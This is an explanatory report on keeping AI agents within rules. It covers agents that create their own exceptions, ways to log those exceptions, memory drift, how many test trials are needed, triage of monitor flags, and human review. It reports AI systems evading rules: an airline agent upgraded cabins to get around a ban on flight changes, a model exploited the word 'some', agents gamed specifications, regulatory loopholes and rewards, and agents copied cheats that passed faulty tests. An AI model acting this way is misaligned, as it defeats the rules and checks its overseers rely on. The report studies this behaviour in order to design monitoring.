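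Lex-C is too strict with the household that shared its energy, because it bars the household from buying more on the grounds that it caused its own shortage. Lex-O replaces Q_C† with Q_C‡, which allows non-compliance if the agent created the exception while following the best route to a goal, did so without extra violations, and could still have complied afterwards.

Alcaraz compared the remedies with the policy that earns the most reward:

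| Case | Most reward | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Blocked road, longer detour | drives on the pavement | drives on the pavement | correct | correct |
| Household that could run short on purpose | buys illegally | correct | correct | correct |
| Household that could share with neighbours | buys illegally | shares but does not buy | shares but does not buy | correct |
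| Tram that could wait | waits, then speeds | correct | correct | correct |
| Tram at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a goal | speeds illegally | correct | correct | correct |
| **Correct cases** | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

With any of the three remedies, the tram can wait for the extra passengers at the busy stop, then keep to the speed limit and make up the time by shortening the next stop.

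The comparison policy makes for a weak test. It broke the rule openly in three cases and created an exception only in the simple tram case, because violations carried no penalty. A better test would have used an agent that puts avoiding violations ahead of reward, as norm-guided learning does. A household that can't make illegal purchases can profit only by running short on purpose.

### Who decides which goals are legitimate

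Alcaraz built the six cases, like the definition and the remedies, from three factors: who caused the exception, whether a compliant path existed and whether there was a second goal. The environments have only a handful of states, and each action always has the same result. Lex-O's perfect score therefore shows that it implements the definition, but is little evidence of how it would do on a ward. Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method guarantees that norm avoidance won't occur.

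People also have to label the goals by hand, and their labels can determine the verdict. Alcaraz thinks the generous household should reach both its goals, but suggests Lex-C to readers who disagree. A goal can also serve as a pretext. Suppose the hospital labels "few side effects" as a goal of treatment alongside "recovery". The lowest dose of the first drug is the best route to few side effects, so Lex-O would excuse the failure that follows and allow the reserved drug. The hospital restricts that drug to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, which too low a dose of the first drug can encourage, but Lex-O's calculation doesn't include resistance. Comparing paths to labelled goals can substitute for the rule's purpose only if the people who label the goals have that purpose in mind.

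### Language models and the letter of the rule

Language-model agents have found similar ways around rules they weren't trained on. Anthropic describes one in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. In a simulated airline, the rules forbade changes to basic economy flights but let passengers upgrade their cabin. The model upgraded customers first, so that the ban no longer applied, and then changed their flights. The benchmark marked these answers wrong, so the model wasn't trying to raise its score. Its written reasoning expressed sympathy for customers in distress, such as one whose relative had died.

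By Alcaraz's definition, this is norm avoidance unless the customer also wanted the better cabin. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, argues that the airline's rules don't settle the matter because they don't specify whether a ticket still counts as basic economy after an upgrade. The benchmark accepted the upgrade route for one customer and rejected it for another. Three models used the route in two of 12 attempts to help the second customer. An airline might welcome it, because the passenger pays for the upgrade. Someone has to establish what the airline wanted before calling the behaviour evasion.

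In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, it always answered "more than one". It interpreted the request correctly but acted on the reading that suited its goal. However, the researchers had assigned that goal, and several other models gave away more, so the result shows an ability more than a general tendency.

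Reinforcement learning seems to make models more likely to score well through actions that nobody intended. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often this happened in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one setting, a customer-service agent could score well by sharing its rating link less often with angry customers. Across four pairs of models, the version with more reinforcement learning took such unintended actions 32 to 170 per cent more often.

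Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to the hospital's problem. They rebuilt 32 real regulations without the amendments that had closed loopholes, and trained a model to score well in simulations of each. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model produced strategies that matched, on average, 61 per cent of the missing amendments. Sampling many plans from the same model without this training matched 54 per cent, so the model already had much of this ability before training. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the number of loopholes found. When asked to review the strategies, the model labelled only 37 per cent as exploitative.

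### Recording who caused an exception

A monitor that evaluates exceptions already has the information to count how often the recommender uses them. It could also log the event that made each exception true and who caused it. The rule's automaton would then need two exempt states, one for exceptions that the agent caused and one for all others.

For immediate effects, the monitor could work like Wu and Gong's Sentinel, which simulates what a proposed action would change. If an exception doesn't apply before the action but would apply afterwards, the monitor would attribute the change to the agent. This would catch the cabin upgrade at once, although a person would still have to judge whether the customer wanted the better seat.

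The low dose is harder to detect, because the drug fails two days later and might have failed at any dose. Q_D is meant for such delayed effects, but the agent learns it during training, so it isn't available for a commercial recommender that nobody can inspect. The hospital could compare groups of patients instead. If the first drug fails in 20 per cent of patients treated on the recommender's advice and in 12 per cent of similar patients whose doctors chose the dose, someone should check the doses. The difference wouldn't prove that the recommender was avoiding the rule, because its patients may have been sicker.

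Alcaraz also warns that two agents could each create the exception that the other needs, so that each agent's exception would have an outside cause. The log therefore has to cover the whole team's actions. On a hospital ward, the team might be one program that sets the dose, another that chooses the next drug, and a doctor who approves both.

### Writing narrower exceptions

The hospital could instead rewrite the exception. The tram's rule, for example, might permit speeding only after a delay that the tram did not cause. But this would move the same problem to the labelling function, which would have to determine why the tram was late.

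A better exception depends on a fact that the agent can't influence. For example, the protocol could permit the reserved drug when a laboratory finds, in a sample taken before treatment, that the bacteria resist the first drug. The agent can't change that result by giving a low dose. However, the first drug can also fail for other reasons, and patients for whom it does would need a doctor's approval to get the reserved drug. Narrowing an exception often affects people who have a legitimate reason to use it. A law against adopting dogs during a lockdown, for instance, would also have stopped people who simply wanted a dog.

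Software can sometimes close the loophole. In the online shop that Cao studied alongside the airline, changing an order also changed its status, and the system then rejected further changes. The shop's rules were ambiguous in two places, but no agent could exploit the ambiguity. An airline's booking system could likewise keep the original fare class on record after an upgrade.

For language models, stating a rule's purpose can help. Anthropic reports that its model stopped using the loopholes once the policy included the aim of preventing any path to a changed flight. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions not to exploit particular features of a task reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Loopholes are even harder to close when the model continues to train. Liu and colleagues added a new restriction each time their model found a loophole, continuing for 100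 rounds in five of the simulations. The model kept finding loopholes, and some of its later plans reworded the old trick to fit the new restrictions. A hospital whose recommender keeps learning should therefore continue logging exceptions after narrowing them.

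## Keeping the checks valid as the agent and the rules change

A test result applies only to one version of the recommender, in one setting, under one version of the protocol. When any of these changes, the hospital has to work out which results still hold. Repeating every test after every change is impractical. But if the hospital retests only when the manufacturer releases new software, it will miss changes that happen without a release.

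### Four sources of change

The manufacturer can update the recommender's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The recommender can store *memories or skills* and use them in later cases while its weights stay the same. Its *context*, which includes messages from other agents and records of their work, can change. The *environment* can also change, for instance when a new strain of bacteria or a new laboratory test reaches the ward.

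| What changes | Example on the ward | Checks that stay valid | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The manufacturer retrains the recommender on last winter's cases | The monitor's rules, and filters that judge an order by the patient's record | Tests of the recommender, proofs about its learned policy, decision trees fitted to it, labels that depend on how it words its messages |
| Memory or skills | The recommender stores a summary of a case that went well | The same | The same, with the new memory loaded |
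| Context | Another program's accepted orders appear in its input | The same | Tests that ran the recommender on its own |
| Environment | A new laboratory test replaces an old one | The automata, and rules whose terms keep their meaning | Labelling functions, a shield's model of what actions lead to, a Bayesian network's probabilities, tests on the old kind of patient |

Rules that people wrote separately from the learned model hold up well under the first three changes because they never depended on the model. The fourth is more dangerous for them. For example, if the laboratory starts reporting an infection marker in a different unit, the labelling function may misjudge which drugs have failed, even though nobody has changed the recommender or the rule.

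### Compliance lost through ordinary work

*Self-evolving* agents update their own weights, memory, tools or ways of working. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects an agent's readiness to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these notes but only 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps.

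An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent saw a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of 2025 chose an action that matched past successes but harmed the user or the organisation. For example, a medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

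In those cases the memories themselves were misleading. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks, kept the weights fixed, and found that all seven still became less safe. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of harmful web tasks without memories and 50 per cent with them. In a simulated household, the figure rose from 21 to 29 per cent. When the agents kept learning during use, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level.

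To test whether the longer prompt explained this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful web tasks, close to the original figure, so the content of the memories was responsible. They attribute the effect to the memories covering how to complete a task but hardly ever when to decline it. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents turn down harmless tasks.

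These agents broke general safety rules rather than a local protocol, and newer models may be more robust. But a recommender's memory of successful cases would have the same bias, because it would record the drugs doctors gave but seldom those they rightly withheld. The recommender could also lose useful habits, such as checking the allergy record. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose skills they had already mastered, whether they change their workflow, skills, weights or memory.

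### What other agents do

An agent can start to break a rule after seeing what a colleague does, even if nothing else about the agent has changed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

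Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' work, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Their weights had not changed, and their instructions still forbade cheating.

The cheat in the record accounts for only part of the gap between 7 and 94 per cent. The team instructions also said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In a later experiment that kept the sentence and varied only the record, cheating rose from 44 per cent with no accepted cheat in the record to 96 per cent with one. For GPT-4.1 it rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

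A cheat could still influence other agents after it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Adding a line to the record to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record showed as accepted.

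According to Vaid, the label may act as permission, or the record may simply supply a method to agents that could find no honest way to pass. Both probably contribute, since the label greatly changed how often agents cheated, but most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

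All the tasks were programming problems with a test that nobody could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A ward is different, but it also has a shared record that shows accepted orders next to the rules they may have broken. The hospital should therefore test how its recommender behaves when it can see such a record, including some accepted breaches. Any flag from the monitor should come before the order enters the record as accepted.

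### How many trials a new test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to show that its recommender breaks the antibiotic rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials with no violations. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs about 47,000 trials.

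The count of trials starts again after each update, because the earlier trials tested a different system. A hospital with 200 relevant recommendations a day needs 150 days to collect 30,000. If the manufacturer updates the system every month, the hospital collects only 6,000 between updates. It can then show, at best, a rate below 1 in 2,000, and only by the time the next version arrives. A recommender that learns from every case is even harder to check, since no two trials test quite the same system.

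One answer is to test a frozen copy of the agent on stored patient records. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for agents that learn to trade. After each of five updates, the benchmark freezes the agent's memory and runs a read-only copy on test cases, so the agent cannot learn from them. Most learning histories did little damage to earlier abilities, but a minority did a lot. Two hospitals that bought the same recommender may therefore need separate tests, because each copy will have learned from different patients.

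A monitor can score 30,000 stored cases automatically, so the test may take hours instead of months. But the test must use cases where the recommender could break the rule, and 30,000 entries about 500 patients provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. If developers keep adjusting the system until it passes on the same stored cases, a clean result is also weaker evidence that it will follow the rule with new patients.

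Replay has another weakness when the system chooses what to look at. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) deals with agents that store skills for reading images and must decide whether each skill is still worth using when the underlying model changes. A proper retest takes two to four model requests per task. Showing the new model the image details that the old one selected takes only one, but the result is biased because the new model might have selected others. Similarly, if a recommender searches the patient's notes, replaying the old version's search would not reveal that the new version has stopped looking for earlier drugs.

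A filter outside the recommender greatly reduces the number of test cases needed. If the recommender proposes a forbidden drug in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those proposals, then fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases end in a forbidden order. The hospital would test the recommender on about 300 relevant cases and the filter on about 300 known breaches. If neither fails a test, the hospital can be 90 per cent confident that both bounds hold. After updating the recommender, it would repeat the first test, and the second only if the new version might break the rule in ways that the filter's test did not include.

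### Deciding what to recheck

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends an impact analysis for every change relevant to safety. A minor change may need only tests of the functions it affects, whereas a change to the system's core behaviour or its authority may need a new evaluation. It is hard to know in advance which changes are minor. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a few notes about software problems would have counted as minor if judged by the size of the edit.

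Sorting changes by what depends on them is safer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a graph that links each permission to the evidence behind it and each piece of evidence to its assumptions. When something changes, a program follows the links and re-evaluates only the permissions the change could affect. An agent that has learned something new does not automatically keep its earlier authority.

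Each change in authority also gets a new version number. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, and the gateway rejects the waiting order. A hospital that lets its recommender order low-risk drugs directly could use the same scheme. After retraining, the system would go back to making suggestions until it passed its tests, and orders still in the queue would need fresh approval. Staff would also have time to learn how the new version differs from the old one. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading, where it worked as specified.

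If a recheck fails, the hospital will want to undo the change. It can reverse a change to the weights by reinstalling the old version. Changes to memory are harder to undo, because memories, search indexes, skills and files can keep an update's influence after someone removes its source, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. If the recommender has turned a bad case into a general tip, deleting the case leaves the tip in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad memory, or on whether the fault returns when learning resumes. The recommender should at least record which cases each stored item came from.

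### Drift detection and rare violations

Drift detection looks for changes that nobody has announced. A program compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period, such as the month after the last full test, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no rules, so it can pick up changes that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

It is poor at detecting rare violations. Suppose the recommender makes 1,000 recommendations a week and proposes the reserved antibiotic in 5 per cent of them, nearly always with good reason. If forbidden proposals then rise tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 recommendations to 1 in 1,000, the drug's overall share rises only from 5 to 5.09 per cent, while chance alone moves the weekly figure by about 0.7 percentage points either way. A detector that monitored this share would need around 460,000 recommendations, or almost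 nine years, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. An ordinary flu season could also trigger it without a single breach.

A monitor that checks each recommendation against the rule does far better. Over three weeks, the expected number of violations is 0.3 at the old rate and three at the new one. If the hospital treats two flags in three weeks as an alarm, it will detect the change 80 per cent of the time and get a false alarm 4 per cent of the time, provided the labels are right. Drift detection is more useful for changes the monitor can't assess, such as a slow increase in the use of exceptions.

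*Self-monitoring Adaptive AI Agents Operating in Open Worlds*, by Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, describes HYDRA, an agent with built-in drift detection. HYDRA monitors for objects it doesn't recognise, actions whose effects differ from its predictions, and unexpected changes in its reward. These monitors are suited to detecting changes in the environment, but none would react if a recommender began to break the protocol and its patients still recovered as well as before.

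### Limits on what the system may learn

HYDRA also differs from most learning systems by storing what it learns in an explicit model of its environment, which it uses to plan. When the model's predictions fail, HYDRA searches for a set of small changes that makes the model fit the observations. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, one repair adds 0.3 to the model's pole length and leaves the cart's mass, gravity and the other constants unchanged. An engineer can read this repair and decide whether to accept it. However, a repair only has to fit what the agent has observed, so it can be readable and still reflect the wrong cause.

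When nobody can read a system, people can at least restrict which parts of it learning may change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) includes *adaptation bounds* in an agent's constraints, along with limits on what it may observe and do. These bounds define which updates learning may make. Learning may not change the agent's authority or hard constraints, which can change only with explicit approval. Ferreira also asks for a record of what changed and why, with earlier versions kept and changes reversible where possible.

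On the ward, the bounds might look like this:

| The recommender may learn freely | A named person must approve | Only the protocol committee may change |
|---|---|---|
| How patients with a given condition tend to respond to a permitted drug | New stored skills, new data sources, changes to the labelling function | The rules, their exceptions and the recommender's authority to place orders |

Ferreira's proposal is purely theoretical, but some working systems follow the same principle. *Mimir* (2026) describes an agent that controls irrigation and draws lessons from recurring problems. Those lessons can influence its later reasoning, but they cannot relax a safety bound, change the scoring rule or bypass the fixed procedure that selects an action. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) mentions a robot system, RegenHarness, whose updating program is not allowed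 to weaken the rule for accepting updates.

Bounds of this kind keep the rules intact but don't ensure that agents follow them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents became less safe even though their weights were fixed and every memory came from a harmless task. A bound that allowed such memories would have permitted each of those updates. Items in the middle column of the table therefore need a test of behaviour as well as a signature, and even those in the first column need the monitor.

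### When the rules change

The protocol changes too. With a separate rule base, the monitor can apply an amendment from the next case, and the hospital can run the new rule over last month's logged recommendations to see at once how many would raise a flag. If none would, the old trials still count as evidence under the new rule, as long as nothing else has changed.

An amendment to a rule has to specify when it takes effect and whether it covers cases already under way. Suppose the committee shortens the deadline for reviewing an antibiotic from 48 hours to 24, with effect from noon on Monday. A patient who began treatment at nine on Sunday morning and has not yet had the review would already be three hours past the new deadline, so the monitor would report a breach that nobody could have avoided. The log should also record which version of the rule produced each verdict.

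The amendment does not change what the recommender has already learned. An agent trained with separate objectives can switch a known norm off and on, but it needs retraining to follow a new one. The hospital also cannot count on the system to learn the change from experience. Lin and colleagues let their agents learn a market relation from three episodes, then reversed the relation and gave them two more. None of the methods adapted reliably, and the one that gained most after the reversal did worse on ordinary new cases than an agent that learned nothing. These agents were learning price patterns, not norms, but a recommender that had inferred the old protocol from past orders would face a similar task.

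Stored reasoning also goes out of date. *Many Steps into One* (2026) treats reusing a remembered line of reasoning as a statistical test that must restart when the underlying facts change, and shows that safe reuse depends on some notice of the change. A hospital knows exactly when a rule is amended, so it can suspend all stored reasoning that depends on the old version.

### Software that revises the norms

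So far, people have decided whether a rule should change. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, describes a system that makes this decision itself. In their example, a city council wants shorter journeys and fewer accidents. The council can require self-driving cars to follow one of two navigation services, and junctions to use adaptive lights, fixed lights or priority signs. With 12 possible sets of these rules and four contexts (day or night, normal or extreme weather), there are 12⁴ = 20,736 ways to assign a set to each context.

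A Bayesian network learns how the norms relate to the council's objectives. It has variables for the context, for each objective, and for whether agents obeyed each norm, broke it, or were not subject to it. Once its probabilities settle, the system checks whether the objectives are likely enough to be met. If they aren't, it finds the context with the worst results and considers each norm in force there:

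- If success is more likely without the norm, it suggests dropping or relaxing the norm.
- If success is more likely when agents break the norm than when they obey it, it suggests relaxing the norm.
- If obedience helps but failures mostly coincide with violations, it suggests a stricter or different norm.
- If obedience helps and failures occur despite it, it suggests leaving the norm alone or making it stricter.

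The system then adopts an untried set of norms that fits the suggestions and repeats the cycle. A second version of the method also takes into account how well agents obey the norms overall and suggests one type of revision at a time.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested both versions in a traffic simulation of Eichstätt, a German town, with 600 cars by day and 300 by night. They used 84 of the possible configurations and compared their methods with three searches that ignored the effects of the norms. The table gives the average number of revisions before each method found an acceptable configuration:

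| Required probability of success | Acceptable configurations | Three uninformed searches | Norm-by-norm method | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 15 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 77.1 | 64.9 | 79.7 |

Knowledge about the norms saved many revisions when several configurations were good enough, but hardly helped when only two were. This was because those two differed a lot from the rest, and the methods try similar configurations first. Every search succeeded because each could continue until it had tried every configuration. Even the best configuration met the objectives only 54 per cent of the time.

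On a ward, the method could wrongly suggest relaxing a rule. If the objective is recovery within a week and patients recover slightly faster on the reserved antibiotic, the network will show that success is more likely when doctors break the rule, and the method will suggest relaxing it. But the rule exists to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, which the objective leaves out. Doctors may also break the rule for a particular kind of patient, and the network can't correct for how those patients differ unless it has a variable for that difference.

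The method also assumes a perfect monitor and agents that behave consistently, so that the probabilities settle before the next revision. With a recommender that learns from each outcome, they may never settle. Every configuration the system tries is also an experiment. Fifteen poor ones do no harm in a simulation, but in a hospital each would apply to real patients for weeks or months.

### Who should authorise a revision

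The network's findings are still useful as advice. If a rule seems to do harm in one context, the protocol committee should hear about it, along with the number of cases behind the estimate. Whoever issued the rule should decide whether to change it, because that body knows the rule's purpose and is accountable for the result. A committee can amend its own restriction on an antibiotic but can't relax a duty set by national law.

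Neither the manufacturer nor the recommender should be able to approve a rule change, since a weaker rule would make the product look more compliant. Emergencies need a faster process. If the first-line drug runs out on a Saturday night, the pharmacist on duty could suspend the restriction for 48 hours. The restriction would then return unless the committee had extended the suspension, and the committee could review that weekend's cases afterwards.

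### Legal provisions on continued learning

The European Union's AI Act addresses learning after deployment in two places. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, the feedback loop in which accepted recommendations become training data. After a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

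These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Treatment software that counts as a medical device would normally be subject to the later date.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

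Both arrangements resemble adaptation bounds, with a regulator's review instead of a formula. But regulators assess the product in general, not its fit with one hospital's protocol. A change within the plan could make the recommender more accurate overall but also more likely to propose the reserved antibiotic. The hospital's contract should therefore require the manufacturer to announce every update and supply a copy for testing before the update reaches the ward.

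## Dividing the work between people and the monitor

A flag has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. Before switching the monitor on, a hospital has to settle who receives each flag, who may override the protocol and who answers for the outcome. One workable division is this:

| Task | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules, the exceptions and the threshold for a flag | The protocol committee | Figures on flags, overrides and outcomes |
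| Compare each recommendation with the rules | The monitor | The full patient record |
| Decide whether a flag is real | A named pharmacist on each shift | Time, the rule and the facts behind the flag |
| Override a rule for one patient | The treating doctor | A quick way to record the reason |
| Answer for the arrangement as a whole | The hospital's management | Control of staffing and contracts |

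A doctor who overrides a rule is responsible for that decision. But if management sends one pharmacist more flags than anyone could read, management should be responsible for the breaches the pharmacist misses.

### How many flags are real

Suppose the hospital's AI systems take 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them break a rule. The monitor catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other actions. It raises 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its flags are correct. At two minutes per flag, the pharmacist needs about seven hours to read them all.

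The hospital could improve the monitor or add a second, costlier check, such as a language model that reads the patient's notes. Suppose this check passes on 90 per cent of the real flags and 5 per cent of the false ones:

| Arrangement | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 |
| Monitor that catches 99% of breaches | 9.9 | 200 | 5% | 0.1 |
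| Monitor that wrongly flags only 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% | 1 |
| Original monitor plus second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.9 |

Catching more breaches hardly changes the share of flags that are real breaches, because nearly all the flags come from the 9,990 legitimate actions. The second check cuts the pharmacist's reading time to about 36 minutes but nearly doubles the number of missed breaches. It runs on only 209 actions, so at 10 cents each it would cost about $21 a day, compared with $1,000 for checking every action.

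These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If half the false flags come from gaps in the patient record, the second check may wrongly confirm all 100 of those and 5 of the other 100. Only 7 per cent of the confirmed flags would then be real.

Triage means sorting flags by urgency. The pharmacist might immediately see the 30 flags that concern an imminent or irreversible act and leave the others for a daily review. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make the flags more accurate. Sorting them by rule can improve accuracy. If one badly written rule produces 120 of the false flags and only one of the real ones, suspending its flags until the committee rewrites it raises the share of real flags from 4 to 9 per cent.

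### When an alert is worth the interruption

In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) describe monitoring assistants they built for an army unit with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and for a team of a few robots. A person remained responsible for what each team did. They cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 per cent of alarms were false, and warn that people soon ignore an assistant that alerts them to every possible problem.

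Their solution separates the value of a piece of information from the value of an alert about it. Information is valuable if it helps someone make a decision, but has no value if they already know it. The value of an alert also depends on how much it disrupts their work. Important news may therefore have to wait while someone deals with an emergency, and it may be worth repeating old news if someone seems to have forgotten it just before they need it. On the ward, a reminder at 15:50 that nobody has told the nurse about the 15:30 alert contains nothing new, but it could prevent a breach at 16:00.

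The army system sorted alerts into four levels of priority, presented each level differently, and could show only the highest at busy times. Experts in the field judged fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts to be unwanted, but that figure does not count the useful alerts that the system held back. A hospital that copied the idea would hide the most flags when the ward was busiest, which may also be when staff and software break the most rules. The hospital should log every flag it withholds and review them later.

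### How well people check an AI system's work

Even when a monitor's flags are few and accurate, people still have to judge the recommendations it did not flag. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of supervision with 36 people, each of whom had a coding agent write six small programs. Two programs were correct, two visibly failed an automatic check, and two contained a fault the check missed. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

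The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the programs they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but those with more experience with AI agents did not.

A recommendation that the monitor doesn't flag is like a program that has passed its check. People may take the lack of a flag as approval, although the monitor checks recommendations only against the written rules.

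A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct program in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a pharmacist who sees one real breach among 23 flags will usually have just dismissed a false one, so any extra care prompted by an earlier breach may have faded.

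Participants caught 28 per cent of silent faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. Practice may explain part of the gain. A hospital could give its reviewers similar feedback by adding a few invented patients with known breaches to the daily list. Management would also learn what share of breaches the reviewers catch.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people also tend to revise their opinion of an AI system too slowly, after both successes and failures, and recommends displaying the system's record. For example, the pharmacist might see beside each flag that 11 of the last 40 flags under the same rule were correct.

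The closest evidence on whether explaining a flag helps comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). It reports three studies, with 12 participants in each, of an agent that carries out tasks on the web and lists its steps. In the first study, the participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets.

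The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

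This suggests that a flag should show the rule and the facts that triggered it, with a link to each entry in the record, instead of the recommender's reasoning. A pharmacist can check a fact such as "No earlier antibiotic since admission on 3 May", but a plausible argument for the reserved drug may persuade them without giving them anything to check. None of the three studies tested flags of this kind.

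*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Pharmacists who know their patients may do better than the participants in those experiments, or worse if they are tired and have 200 flags to read.

### When a better system makes the team worse

People who work with an AI system long enough learn when they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the right answer without Marvin, for no gain or loss.

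Marvin, the AI adviser, was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they did worse than teams whose AI had not improved.

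In an invented example, the old version gets 80 out of 100 objects right, and an experienced player accepts exactly those 80, earning $3.20. The new version gets 85 right, but these include only 70 of the original 80. A player who keeps accepting the same 80 answers now gains $2.80 on the 70 that are still right and loses $1.60 on the other 10, leaving $1.20.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*:

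C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, C is 70/80, or 0.875. In a test on real hospital data, researchers trained one model to predict patients' deaths from 200 examples and another from 5,000. The second was more accurate overall but was right in only 40 per cent of the cases that the first had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised the score, at first with little loss of accuracy.

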